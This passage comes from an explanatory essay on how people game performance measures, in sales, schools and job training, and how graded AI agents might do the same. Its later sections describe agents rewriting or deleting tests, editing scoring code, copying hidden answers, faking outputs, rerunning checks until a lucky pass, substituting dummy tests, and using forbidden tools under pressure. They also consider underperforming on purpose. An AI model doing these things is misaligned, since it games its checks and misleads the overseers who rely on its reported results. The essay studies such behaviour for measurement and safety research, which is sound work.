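Kishore and colleagues estimate that the commission raised sales per person by about 24%. This result is less certain than the one on timing. Average quarterly sales per person rose by only 10%, and the 24% figure comes from a model that adjusts for territory, month, team size and quota. The estimate more than doubles if the model leaves out quotas, which the company had cut as part of the switch.

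The main difficulty is that every territory switched to the new plan in the same month. Anything else that changed in October 2008 would affect the figures in the same way, and adjusting for the calendar cannot separate its effect from the plan's. The drug market had been growing at double-digit rates, which could by itself account for a 10% rise. Kishore and colleagues avoided a control group because salespeople might have changed their behavior if they knew that colleagues were on a different plan.

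Some evidence still suggests that the plan helped. Only 14% of salespeople had reached their quarterly quota under the bonus, so many probably had little reason to try. Under the commission, 60% reached the lower quota. The estimated gain was 41.5% at the tenth percentile of productivity and 20% at the ninetieth, and it isn't obvious why general market growth would favor weak territories.

However, a bonus with an easier quota might also have motivated these people. The company had set the two plans to pay the same at a level of sales that few salespeople reached, and the commission paid more to anyone who sold between 70% and 100% of that amount. Average incentive pay rose by a factor of 2.4, although the increase equaled only about 8% of the additional revenue. So some of the gain may have come from giving more people a realistic chance of extra pay, rather than from replacing a jump in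 pay with a steady rate.

The switch also made salespeople visit doctors less, with average visits falling from 10.1 to 7.9 a day, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.9 to 6.7. After reaching the quota, salespeople increased their doctor visits from 8.0 to 13.0 a day under the bonus but cut them from 8.5 to 6.9 under the commission. The company penalized anyone whose visits fell below a quarterly minimum of about 7.5 a day, and some salespeople seem to have done little more than that minimum.

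The harm from this neglect is unknown, because doctors' loyalty affects sales only slowly. The visit counts also came from the salespeople's own reports, which managers checked at random. A salesperson who had already earned the bonus had time to visit more doctors, but managers could not use sales figures to confirm that the visits took place.

### Daily instead of monthly quotas

A shorter measurement period gives people who start badly another chance sooner. *The Effects of Quota Frequency* (Chung, Narayandas and Chang, 2021) reports a test of this at a Swedish retail chain with about 350 salespeople in more than 80 stores. In May 2015 the chain replaced monthly quotas with daily ones in all but five stores, which served as the control group.

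Sales rose 11.7% among the weakest quarter of salespeople and fell 8.1% among the strongest quarter. The weak salespeople had tended to give up once they fell too far behind for the month. The strong ones turned to cheaper products, which reduced the chain's profit.

An invented example shows why a daily quota favors cheap products. A salesperson who focuses on televisions might sell one for $3,000 on two days out of five, averaging $1,200 a day. A colleague who sells headphones and cables might take in $1,000 every day. If the daily quota is $1,000, the television seller misses it on three days out of five, while her colleague always meets it. Over a month, the television seller's good and bad days average out, and she sells more than her colleague.

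*The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, adds that customers returned fewer goods under daily quotas, which partly offset the loss of high-margin sales. It also reports that the best salespeople gave up more often early in the month. A slow morning may be enough to make a daily quota seem out of reach, while a monthly quota leaves time to catch up after a bad day in the first week.

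The control group makes this a better test than simply comparing April with May, when shoppers may want different things. But five stores are a small control group, and one month is too short to show whether the effects last. The experiment is also mainly about effort and product choice. Daily quotas create a new boundary every evening, and a salesperson who has met today's quota could ask a customer to come back tomorrow. But less is at stake each day, so whether a shorter period increases or reduces timing gaming depends on how easily people can move their sales.

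### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Random assignment is the best way to rule out other explanations. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 Kenyan primary schools. At 50 of them, chosen at random, teachers could win prizes in 1998 and 1999. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary and depended on the average score of pupils in grades 4 to 8 on the government's district exams.

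The organizers had anticipated some of the tricks that American schools used. Schools could not gain by keeping weak pupils away, because a pupil who missed the exam received 15 out of 100 in six subjects and zero in the seventh, while guessing on a multiple-choice exam would usually earn about 25. They also could not gain by recruiting strong pupils, because only pupils enrolled at the start counted.

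In the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the formula that determined the prizes. Most of this gain came from attendance at the exam. If p is the share of pupils who sit the exam and T is their average score, the formula is

F = pT + (1 − p) × 12.9

where 12.9 is the average score assigned to an absent pupil. The program raised p by 7 percentage points. With T at about 38, this added 0.07 × (38 − 12.9), or about 1.8 points. Pupils who sat the exam scored about 1.7 points higher, but only 59% of pupils sat it, so this added just 1.0 point. Higher attendance therefore explains about two-thirds of the gain.

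The rule was meant to discourage schools from letting pupils drop out, but the dropout rate didn't change. Schools raised the score by persuading pupils who were already enrolled to take the exam. That isn't necessarily bad, since some pupils had stayed away because the exam cost about $2.

Teachers also seem to have focused more on the exam than on general learning. They held more preparation sessions, but they were absent about as often as before, and pupils reported no more homework. Yet 75% of the teachers said in a survey about the program that they had assigned more homework, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on testimony alone. Scores did not rise significantly on separate exams that had no effect on the prizes. On one of these exams, pupils in the prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write the answer.

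The gain on the prize formula vanished in the year after the program ended. The program's pupils still had slightly higher exam scores than other pupils, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they kept everything they had learned or that they lost it all. Even during the program, the difference between the results on the rewarded and unrewarded exams was not statistically significant.

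A different reward might have worked better. Glewwe and colleagues cite a randomized program in India, studied by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, in which students also improved in subjects without rewards and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. The Kenyan teachers shared prizes across a school and knew the program was temporary, so they had little reason to invest in learning that would take years to show results.

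### Dutch contracts paid only for results

When people are paid for each success, there is no target they can reach by shifting results. The Dutch agency that administers unemployment and disability benefits tried this with the private companies it hired to find people work. In *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, Koning and Heinrich (2013) examined the agency's contracts from 2002 to 2005, which covered about 244,000 clients. Under the usual contract, a company received about half the payment regardless of the outcome and the rest only if the client found a job. The agency gradually introduced contracts that paid only for placements.

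Companies placed 43% of clients under the new contracts and 32% under the old ones. Most of this gap came from the agency mainly using the new contracts for people with better prospects, rather than from the payment rule. Koning and Heinrich therefore compared changes over time for the types of clients who moved to the new contracts with changes for the types who did not. They estimated that full payment by results raised placements by about 2 percentage points.

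The extra placements were all in jobs with contracts of six to twelve months. Placements on longer contracts did not increase, and for disabled clients they may have fallen by about 2 points. The extra placements may still have been worthwhile, since temporary jobs can lead to permanent ones, but they are a weaker success than the total suggests.

The new contracts also gave companies a reason to avoid difficult clients. The share of disabled clients whom companies sent back to the agency rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the share who didn't start the program for other reasons rose by 5.5 points. Koning and Heinrich also looked for "parking", in which a company accepts difficult clients but does little for them. Parking should make successful job searches shorter, because companies concentrate on the clients who are easiest to place. Among disabled clients, successful searches were nearly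 a fifth shorter. Among unemployed clients, who were easier to place, there was no sign of either problem, and the placement rate rose by nearly 3 points.

Koning and Heinrich argue that companies had less to gain from timing than American training centers did, because each placement earned the same payment whenever it occurred. Companies also had little control over reporting dates if the agency could see from its own records when someone stopped receiving benefits. Their study doesn't test this directly, but it suggests that a constant rate can leave the other distortions in place, and that they are worse when a company bears all the risk of failing with a difficult client.

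### How the job-training rules evolved

American officials revised the job-training rules several times over about two decades. Courty and Marschke describe a process of trial and error in which the Department of Labor set a measure, local staff learned how to raise it, and the department then changed it.

| Measurement rule | What it made harder | What staff could still do |
|---|---|---|
| On the day a center closes the case, with no time limit | | keep unsuccessful trainees on the books for years |
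| The same, but the case must close after 90 days without services | keeping cases open for years | choose the best day within the window |
| Over the three months after closing, from 1990 | choosing a single good day | contact trainees and employers until week 13 |
| Over six months, with earnings compared before and after, from 2000 | short-term help and picking people who already earned well | pick people whose earnings would recover anyway |

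The first row comes from the program that preceded JTPA. Centers had no money at stake then because the department was still preparing to attach rewards to the scores. Some old files may have stayed open through neglect, but leaving them open also let a center avoid reporting failures.

The 90-day limit ended this practice, but centers could still time their reports within the shorter window. The 1990 rules then measured how many weeks a trainee worked and how much they earned in the three months after the case closed, so the trainee's situation on any single day mattered less. Staff responded with the calls, childcare and transportation they described to Courty and Marschke.

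In 1990 the department also dropped a cost measure that divided a center's spending by the number of trainees who found jobs. Because budgets were fixed, a center could improve this figure only by placing more people, which favored quick help with job searches over long courses. Officials concluded that the measure discouraged longer training. Companies that sold the more expensive courses had also lobbied against it, so the officials' conclusion may not have been the only reason for the change.

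The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which replaced JTPA in 2000, extended the follow-up to six months. *Lessons from the WIA Performance Measures* (Barnow, 2011) gives the definitions that later applied to adults. A center's employment rate counted only people who had no job when they joined, so a trainee who arrived with a job and kept it no longer raised the rate. The retention rate was the share of people employed in the first quarter after leaving who were also employed in both of the next two quarters. Someone who left in February, for example, had to have work in spring, summer and autumn to count as retained, and a call in week 10 would do little to secure that.

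Comparing earnings before and after training was meant to stop centers from choosing people who would earn well anyway, but a center could still gain by choosing people whose earnings had temporarily dropped. People often enter training just after their earnings have fallen. If someone who normally earns $2,000 a month drops to $800, joins a program and then returns to $2,000, the center appears to have raised monthly earnings by $1,200 even if the training did nothing. Courty and Marschke raise this as a weakness of the measure but don't claim to have observed centers exploiting it.

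The 1998 act also weakened a protection against selecting easy cases. JTPA had a statistical model that lowered a center's standard if it served people with poor prospects. Under the new act, federal and state officials negotiated the standards instead, and Barnow argues that this should have strengthened the incentive to choose strong applicants. A 2002 GAO report, cited by Heckman and colleagues, found that the need to meet performance levels might be "the driving factor" in deciding who received services.

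The history of these rules is good evidence that staff noticed them and adapted. We can learn little from it about how much each change helped trainees, because the department changed the rules for the whole country without a comparison group.

### Why a good measure can stop working

Courty and Marschke argue that choosing a measure that closely tracks the department's goal is not enough to prevent this, because the relationship between the two can change once someone rewards the measure.

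Suppose three centers raise their trainees' earnings by $200, $400 and $600, and have employment rates of 50%, 55% and 60%, respectively. The employment rate looks like an excellent measure of how much a center helps its trainees. The department then starts rewarding centers for high employment rates, and the weakest center moves half its caseworkers from training people to timing reports. Its employment rate rises to 65%, the highest of the three, while its effect on earnings falls to $100, still the lowest.

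This is why Courty and Marschke test for gaming by looking for a decline in how well the measure tracks the goal once the reward begins. A decline isn't conclusive, though, because it can also happen when training improves. If the weak centers respond to the reward by training people better, the differences between centers shrink, and chance accounts for more of the differences that remain.

The test also requires a good estimate of the goal itself, both before and after the change. In job training, this took a seven-year experiment. Courty and Marschke conclude that an organization can find out how easily people will game a measure only by trying it, and should expect to keep watching and revising it. For some organizations, the measure may not be worth that effort.

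### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Best available evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of pay | push-back weakened when one company moved closer to it | neglect of work that the measure leaves out |
| Shorter periods | weak salespeople kept trying under daily quotas | strong salespeople turned to small, quick sales |
| Later follow-up | training staff shifted their attention to the new date | slower results and more tracking |
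| Averaging over a period | arithmetic, plus the longer job-training windows | continuous records |
| Unannounced measurement | results fell after announced checks | independent checkers and more exposure to luck |

Constant-rate pay is the best-supported way to prevent timing gaming, because researchers observed both how orders moved and how pay changed. It suits jobs where the measure covers most of what matters. At the pharmaceutical company, the old bonus had an unintended benefit, which was that it gave successful salespeople time to visit doctors. A firm that removes such a bonus may need another way to reward those visits.

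Shorter periods help mainly by keeping people from giving up. In the simulation of the office-equipment company, removing the quarterly bonuses reduced revenue, which points to the same conclusion. A firm could reduce the harm to large sales by using weekly periods instead of daily ones, though the Swedish experiment did not test intermediate periods.

Later follow-up makes a brief improvement less useful, but people can still prepare for it if they know the date. It also delays the discovery of failures. A manager who learns in December that a course was failing in February may already have put two more groups of trainees through it.

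Averaging makes gaming harder because people have to sustain the better figures for the whole period. Suppose a bank normally holds $100bn of assets and sells $20bn for the last day of a 90-day quarter to look safer. A report based only on that day shows $80bn, while a daily average shows $99.8bn. To bring the average down to $80bn, the bank would have to be smaller throughout the quarter, which is presumably what the regulator wants. However, the regulator then needs reliable daily figures, and a bank just above a threshold may still find a small reduction worthwhile.

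Courty and Marschke propose measuring trainees on a random date within a fixed window, much as tax authorities choose returns to audit at random. If a trainee works in only two weeks of a 26-week window, and one of them is week 13, a check in week 13 counts the trainee as a success. A check in a random week has a 2 in 26 chance of doing so, or about 8%, which is also the share of the window that the trainee worked. Over many trainees, one random check per person should therefore give about the same score as checking everyone in all 26 weeks and averaging the results.

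Nobody tested this proposal in the job-training program. The closest evidence comes from cases where people could prepare for the measurement. Fewer English emergency departments met their target once the announced measurement week was over, and the suspicious gains in Chicago's classrooms shrank when outsiders controlled a second test. Random checks work only if the people being judged can't learn the date or do the checking themselves. They are also less fair to small centers, where an award could depend on two or three trainees who happen to be between jobs on the chosen dates.

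## Which of these behaviours are open to a graded AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as editing a file or running a program, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Developers can't check everything an agent does, so they reward a result they can measure, much as the Department of Labor did with its training centers. Whether an agent can game its score in the ways people do depends on how the grading works.

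### How graders score an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the code, makes some changes, runs a few tests and declares that it has finished. Researchers call this sequence, from the instruction to the final submission, a trajectory. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the trajectory ends when the agent signals that it is done or runs out of turns. A grader, which can be a set of tests, another model or a person, then scores the trajectory. The score is often either 1 for passing the tests or 0 for failing.

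Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can also give partial credit, or combine several scores and require the total to reach a threshold.

In training, the score changes the model. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry, describe how a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make successful strategies more likely. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the model shifts toward whatever those 16 did differently. If all 64 pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. In testing, the weights stay the same and people use the score only for information.

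Most tasks also start afresh. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every attempt because leftover files can inflate the score, as happened when its model Claude looked through the history of earlier attempts. So an agent usually has a deadline (a limit on steps or time) and often a threshold, but no later period to shift results to or from.

| Behavior | What it needs | Does grading supply it? |
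|---|---|---|
| Moving results between periods | a second graded period, work that carries over, and a threshold | only if memory, code or a business persists |
| Leaving costs for later | costs that appear after the last measurement | usually |
| Choosing the measurement date | a result that varies by chance, and a choice of which reading counts | if the agent decides when to submit and the grader accepts its reading |
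| Manipulating test conditions | access to what the grader reads | only if developers leave it open |
| Stopping at a threshold | no reward for doing better, and a cost of continuing | pass-or-fail scores supply the first, and limits or penalties on steps the second |
| Holding back to keep targets low | future targets that depend on today's result, and a stake in them | some training supplies the first, but rarely the second |

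### When there is no next quarter

A salesperson who moves an order from one quarter to another gains the difference between what the order earns in each. An agent with separate tasks can't gain this way, because it can't save a finished bug fix for its next task or borrow one from it.

A graded agent can, however, leave problems for later more easily than a salesperson can. It might make a failing test pass with a quick fix that breaks a feature no test covers. A salesperson who pulls orders forward starts the next quarter with fewer orders left to win, but an agent that is graded once has no later score for the damage to lower. Paying a constant rate, the best-supported remedy for timing gaming in people, therefore doesn't help here, because the quick fix still raises the agent's only score.

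Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, point out that standard software benchmarks don't show how an agent's changes affect later work, because every task starts from code that human developers wrote. They gave agents three successive tasks on the same program and ran each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. This shows that agents' changes make later work harder, but not that grading is the reason, since an agent that simply makes mistakes would have the same effect.

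An agent can move results between periods if its work persists. Suppose it delivers two batches of features for the same program, and each batch passes if at least ten features work. If it would finish 12 in the first batch and 8 in the second, it can pass both by holding two finished features back for the second. It would have to know that the second batch was coming, which many tests don't reveal. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) meets some of these conditions, because agents extend their own program over three to eight stages and keep their files from one stage to the next.

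Simulated businesses also persist, but most have only one measurement date. In Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a software company for 500 days and is scored on its cash at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a similar year-long test with a vending machine business. The agent can't shift results into another scoring period, but it can still neglect whatever comes after the end. Research it pays for on day 490 may bring in nothing by day 500, so cutting that research can raise the score.

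This is correct play within the game, which ends after day 500. *Theory of Scene* (2026) makes the same point about a simulated fishery, where using up the fish in the last rounds is the best move if the agents know when the game ends. Such play becomes a problem if developers take the score as evidence of how the agent would run a company that carries on.

Training can also link separate attempts. Ordinary training credits an action only with the score of its own attempt, but the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) also credits it with the scores of later attempts, at a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, scores of 0, 1 and 1 give the first attempt a credit of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, while scores of 1, 0 and 0 give it 1. This is meant to encourage early exploration, which is often sensible, but it would also reward an agent for sacrificing one result to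 improve later ones, as salespeople do when they hold orders back.

### Choosing which result counts

Suppose a program passes a test half the time at random. If an agent can run the test three times and stop at the first pass, it will see a pass in

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%

of its runs, although one fresh check would pass only 50% of the time. With five tries, it would see a pass in about 97%. The training centers raised their employment rates in a similar way, by picking the day on which they reported each trainee.

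Trying several times is not always gaming. If an agent writes three different programs and the third really works, that program will pass a fresh check too. Anthropic distinguishes the chance of at least one success in k attempts from the chance that all k succeed. For the program above, which passes half the time, these are 87.5% and 12.5% with three attempts. The first is a fair measure when one working solution is enough, but the second is the one to use for a program that customers rely on every day.

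The agent also gains nothing from a lucky pass if the grader ignores that result and runs its own check. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (2026), for example, agents decide when they have finished, but the timer and the grader are outside the environment they can change. A research agent often has more freedom because its user sees only the analysis it chooses to report.

If there is no real effect, a standard statistical test still gives a "significant" result 5% of the time. An agent that tries 20 independent analyses therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result. Human analysts can do this too, but *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) notes that their limited time used to restrict how many analyses they could try. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) add in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the 5% rate may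 not hold even when an agent isn't deliberately looking for a favorable result, if it inspects the data before deciding what to test.

One proposed check, which nobody could have run on a training center, is to reset the agent and replay it on different samples of the data. Let λ be how often the agent picks the same analysis when the result looks at least as favorable as the original, divided by how often it picks that analysis overall. If these are 60% and 20%, λ is 3. By Bayes' rule, a reported p-value of 0.03 should then be about 3 × 0.03 = 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The correction requires the agent's choices to be reasonably stable, but nobody needs to know why the agent made them.

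### Changing the test or stopping at the pass mark

A school can raise its pass rate by keeping its weakest pupils at home. Similarly, an agent can raise its score by deleting the tests its program fails, if the grader uses the agent's copy of the tests. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts rewriting tests and altering logs among its most direct forms. Developers can block both by keeping the tests and logs where the agent can't edit them. Schools can't protect their tests as easily, because someone has to be in the room with the pupils.

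A pass-or-fail score gives an agent no reward for improving a program that already passes. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests although some are better engineered. But a salesperson who has met the quota stops partly because selling is tiring, and an agent doesn't get tired. Unless continuing has some drawback for the agent, the score gives it no reason either to stop or to continue.

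Developers often add such a penalty. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to find ways of making chemicals and rewards it only for a complete route. The first 20 calls to a model that suggests reaction steps carry no penalty. Each further call subtracts 0.02 from the reward, up to a total of 0.3. If a complete route earns 1 and the penalty applies whether or not the agent finds one, the 21st call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. The penalty stops growing after the 35th call, so an agent that has searched that long loses no further reward by continuing.

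An agent may also stop at a threshold because it was told to. Anthropic reports that some tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, told agents to reach a certain score but required them to exceed it to pass, which penalized models that followed the instruction. Other agents misjudge when to stop. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that when models could choose when to submit, some submitted too early and others too late.

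Some training resembles a sales quota that rises once it is met. Barber and Denain report that developers might discard a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. A model could in principle keep its tasks easy by failing on purpose. But the score for each attempt doesn't depend on which tasks come later, so ordinary training would discourage this. The model would also need information about how developers choose tasks and some incentive to keep them easy.

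### Trained habits and reasoning from a deadline

An agent can come to game its score in two ways. Training can reinforce a habit that happened to earn high scores, or the agent can read its instructions, see a deadline or threshold, and work out what would raise its score.

A habit forms only if the model occasionally tries the behaviour, the behaviour raises its score, and the same opportunity comes up often enough. The model doesn't need to know about any deadline. A model that has learned to rerun failing tests might do so even on a task that nobody grades.

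An agent can reason from a deadline the first time it sees one, but only if it understands the schedule. Language models have no internal clock, and the agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested differed greatly in how well they kept to a requested duration. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents responded more to repeated reminders that time was short than to being told the limit once. The model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cooperated less when a game had a known end, but mostly didn't change its play in the final round. These are limits of particular models, and training can reduce them. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes a model that learned to check how much time it had left and shorten its reasoning to fit.

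The two ways can overlap, because training may reinforce reasoning about how a grader behaves. A model that often earned points through such reasoning could use it on a grader it has never seen.

### Agents have no pay and no career

One objection to comparing agents with salespeople is that agents can't spend a bonus and don't worry about being fired, so they have nothing to gain.

Training selects behavior by its score, whether or not the model wants anything. Suppose a model attempts a task 64 times, each check passes at random half the time, and the grader accepts the result the model reports. In 32 attempts the model checks once, and about 16 pass. In the other 32 it checks up to three times, stopping if it passes, and about 28 pass. This second group is half the attempts but about 64% of the passes, so training will tend to make repeated checking more common.

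*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops this argument in general terms. A pattern of behavior gains influence if it leads to results that training rewards. A model may behave the same way in training because it wants a high score, because it wants power later and needs to be selected, or because it has a collection of useful habits. The difference matters once conditions change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the account leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives, so it explains habits better than plans. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that reports only the statistical test that worked is distorting the evidence "whether or not it represents the act to itself".

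This reply is strong for gaming that benefits the agent within one graded attempt, such as choosing a lucky result or editing a test. It is much weaker for gaming whose benefit comes later, because ordinary training doesn't reward the agent for it. Having no career may even make some gaming more likely, since an agent has no reputation to lose when somebody finds a broken feature a month later.

A second objection is that people usually know much more than an agent does about how close they are to a threshold. Managers of training centers knew their running total in June, while an agent facing hidden tests may not know whether it has passed. It can't deliberately stop just above a threshold it can't see, though training could still give it habits that usually lead it to stop there.

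Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution more generally, in *EvalSafetyGap*, that the standard categories of failed measurement are "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models. An agent that stops early may be gaming a threshold, or it may wrongly believe it has finished. Telling these apart takes evidence of the mechanism, which should be easier to get for agents than it was for people, because a researcher can run the same agent hundreds of times and randomly vary one rule between runs.

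### Predictions that could fail

If agents repeat a check whose result varies by chance and report a favourable reading, fewer of their results should pass a new check than they reported as passing. The gap should grow with the number of checks they can run without penalty, and disappear for results that are the same on every check. An equally large gap for those results would suggest a different problem, such as false reporting.

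If grading causes agents to leave problems for later work, they should leave fewer when developers also score them on later tasks that build on the same code. An agent that breaks just as many features either way probably lacks the skill to avoid breaking them.

An agent may know in advance that it will deliver two batches of work on the same program. If it games pass marks, we would expect it to move features between the batches when each has a pass mark within reach, but not when every feature earns the same amount. If it moves just as many features in both cases, the pass mark isn't the reason.

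Agents running a simulated company should cut long-term spending more as the end approaches if they know the last day than if the end date is random. Chen and colleagues also ran their simulation for 50 days instead of 500, but that can't test this because a company that runs for only 50 days is a different business from the start.

A researcher could tell agents that 80 is a pass and that higher scores are still welcome, then raise the pass mark to 85 without further training. If agents reason from the stated pass mark, their scores should bunch just above 80 and then just above 85. If they follow a trained habit, their scores should stay near 80 for a while. If scores don't bunch at either mark, even though the agents can see their scores and each extra step carries some penalty, then pass marks affect agents less than quotas affect salespeople.

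## What graded AI agents have been observed to do

Studies from 2025 and 2026 describe AI agents rewriting tests, copying hidden answers and falsifying records to get higher scores. We know much less about whether agents game the timing of their work, because most researchers give an agent one task and grade it once.

### Agents that change the test

According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited tests that involved timing or other measurements. An agent graded on a program's speed can raise its score by making the program faster or by interfering with how the test measures speed. METR described particular cases, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against using them to estimate how common the behavior is.

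Thaman reports how often agents took shortcuts on a benchmark in which 13 models did jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. The benchmark left shortcuts available, much as many public tests do, and Thaman logged every command the agents ran and every file they opened. A run counted as an exploit if, for example, the agent read the grader's files, edited the scoring code or made up the output of a step it had skipped.

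Exploit rates were 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Overall, the rates were highest on tasks that involved speeding up a program. One agent reasoned that it could improve the reported speedup by changing how many times the test ran the code, without making the code much faster. Schools did something similar when they kept weak pupils at home.

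Some of these runs may have been misunderstandings. The instructions didn't forbid the shortcuts, and an agent that finds a file of precomputed answers next to its data might treat it as meant for use. About a quarter of the exploits involved information of this kind. Editing the scoring code or inventing results is harder to excuse. Among the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical, so most of those exploits were not accidental.

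When Thaman closed the shortcuts, for example by moving the grader's files out of reach, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after), which suggests the agents could usually have done the work honestly.

Scoring during training seems to be one source of this behavior. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on rewarding high-scoring attempts. R1-Zero exploited the tests in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3. The two models' later training differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

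Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on logic puzzles. A model sees several trains, some of them eastbound, and has to find the rule that explains which ones, such as having a red car. It can instead list the eastbound trains by name, and a grader that only checks the labels will accept the list. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of the old names fails.

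They then trained two copies of a model the same way, except that one grader checked only the original labels and the other used renamed trains. With the first grader, a gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the second it stayed near zero. Because only the grader differed, this is stronger evidence that a measure causes gaming than almost anything in the research on people. But it comes from one pair of models giving written answers to one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show how often agents with tools game their graders.

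### Exploits in the middle of a run

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, found reward hacking in 314 of 456 trajectories (69%), but this is not a general rate because of how they chose the trajectories. They started with more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and kept only those with complete records. They included exploits that people had deliberately elicited as well as ones that arose naturally. Public checks by the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, supplied 383 of the trajectories. The other two benchmarks supplied only 73, from a combined 31,482 runs.

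The selection matters less for the timing of exploits, although elicited exploits may come at different times from spontaneous ones. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, typically after the agent had done some legitimate work. If each run had one exploit at a random moment, the median would be 50%, so the agents started only a little later than that. By contrast, the software salespeople in Larkin's study closed most of their sales on the last day of the quarter.

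But the two patterns are hard to compare, because an agent often decides for itself when a run ends. Suppose an agent works honestly for 60 steps and then tries an exploit. If the exploit takes another 40 steps to work, the attempt began 60% of the way through the run. If it takes only 10, the attempt began 86% of the way through, although the agent started cheating at the same step. The finding shows that exploits aren't confined to the end of a run, but not how agents respond to a deadline they know about.

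An agent's score often doesn't show whether it cheated. In one task, an agent had to work out which records belonged to the same telecom customer. One agent found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task and submitted those. Another did the matching itself and got the same score. A language model that read only the transcript and the result classified just 36% of runs correctly. Zheng and colleagues' method, which used records from the testing system itself, reached a verdict in seven of every eight runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right.

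### Cheap exploits on very long tasks

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a more useful rate in *SWE-Marathon* because they audited all 1,300 runs in their main experiment. The 20 tasks included rewriting large programs in another language and building a working copy of a chat service. Each task would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and agents had 2 to 10 hours.

In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work that contained one, and none of these earned any reward. These figures cover only exploits that the auditors identified with help from a language model. An exploit that neither the grader nor the audit caught would have counted as an honest success.

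GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

Attempted exploits took much less work than honest runs on the same task, using only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). However, most honest runs failed, and some continued until time ran out, so part of the difference may come from agents that gave up on the real task early.

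Several agents turned to an exploit when the honest route looked too hard. One had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers. After about 25 steps it decided the job was infeasible and arranged for dummy tests to replace the real ones. The grader required at least 3,000 passing tests, and the agent supplied 3,005. This is the closest parallel in these studies to the bunching in sales records, though it is only one run. An agent on another task turned to an exploit around step 1,500, after a lot of honest work.

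Desai and colleagues didn't tell the agents how much time they had, so the exploits can't have been a response to a known time limit. They also used half of the tasks to examine why agents failed.

| Main reason for failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code that was wrong or didn't work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| Stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
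| Checked the work badly | 21 | 4.0% |

The reward hacking row includes every failed run with signs of cheating, even if the code was also broken, but error and poor use of time still explain most of the failures. One agent stopped when its program passed 778 of the 780 tests it could see. Stopping there earned it no reward because the task required passing all of them, but someone who saw only the early finish might suspect that the agent was doing the minimum.

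### Deadlines, haste and difficulty

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put agents under explicit time pressure. Each agent had a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returned an error, and the researchers told the agent that the error wasn't its fault. If the agent kept to the safe tool, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Time was one of six kinds of pressure. The others included money and a shortage of resources.

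All six kinds of pressure made agents more likely to choose the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases under pressure. This is some evidence that deadlines make agents break rules, but the design has two weaknesses as a test of haste. The safe tool never worked, so even an agent with unlimited time would have had to break the rule or leave the task unfinished. The messages also became more urgent as the agent's failures increased, so an agent that switched tools in the tenth round may have been reacting to the pressure or to nine rounds of errors. A better test would use a safe tool that works but takes longer than the time available.

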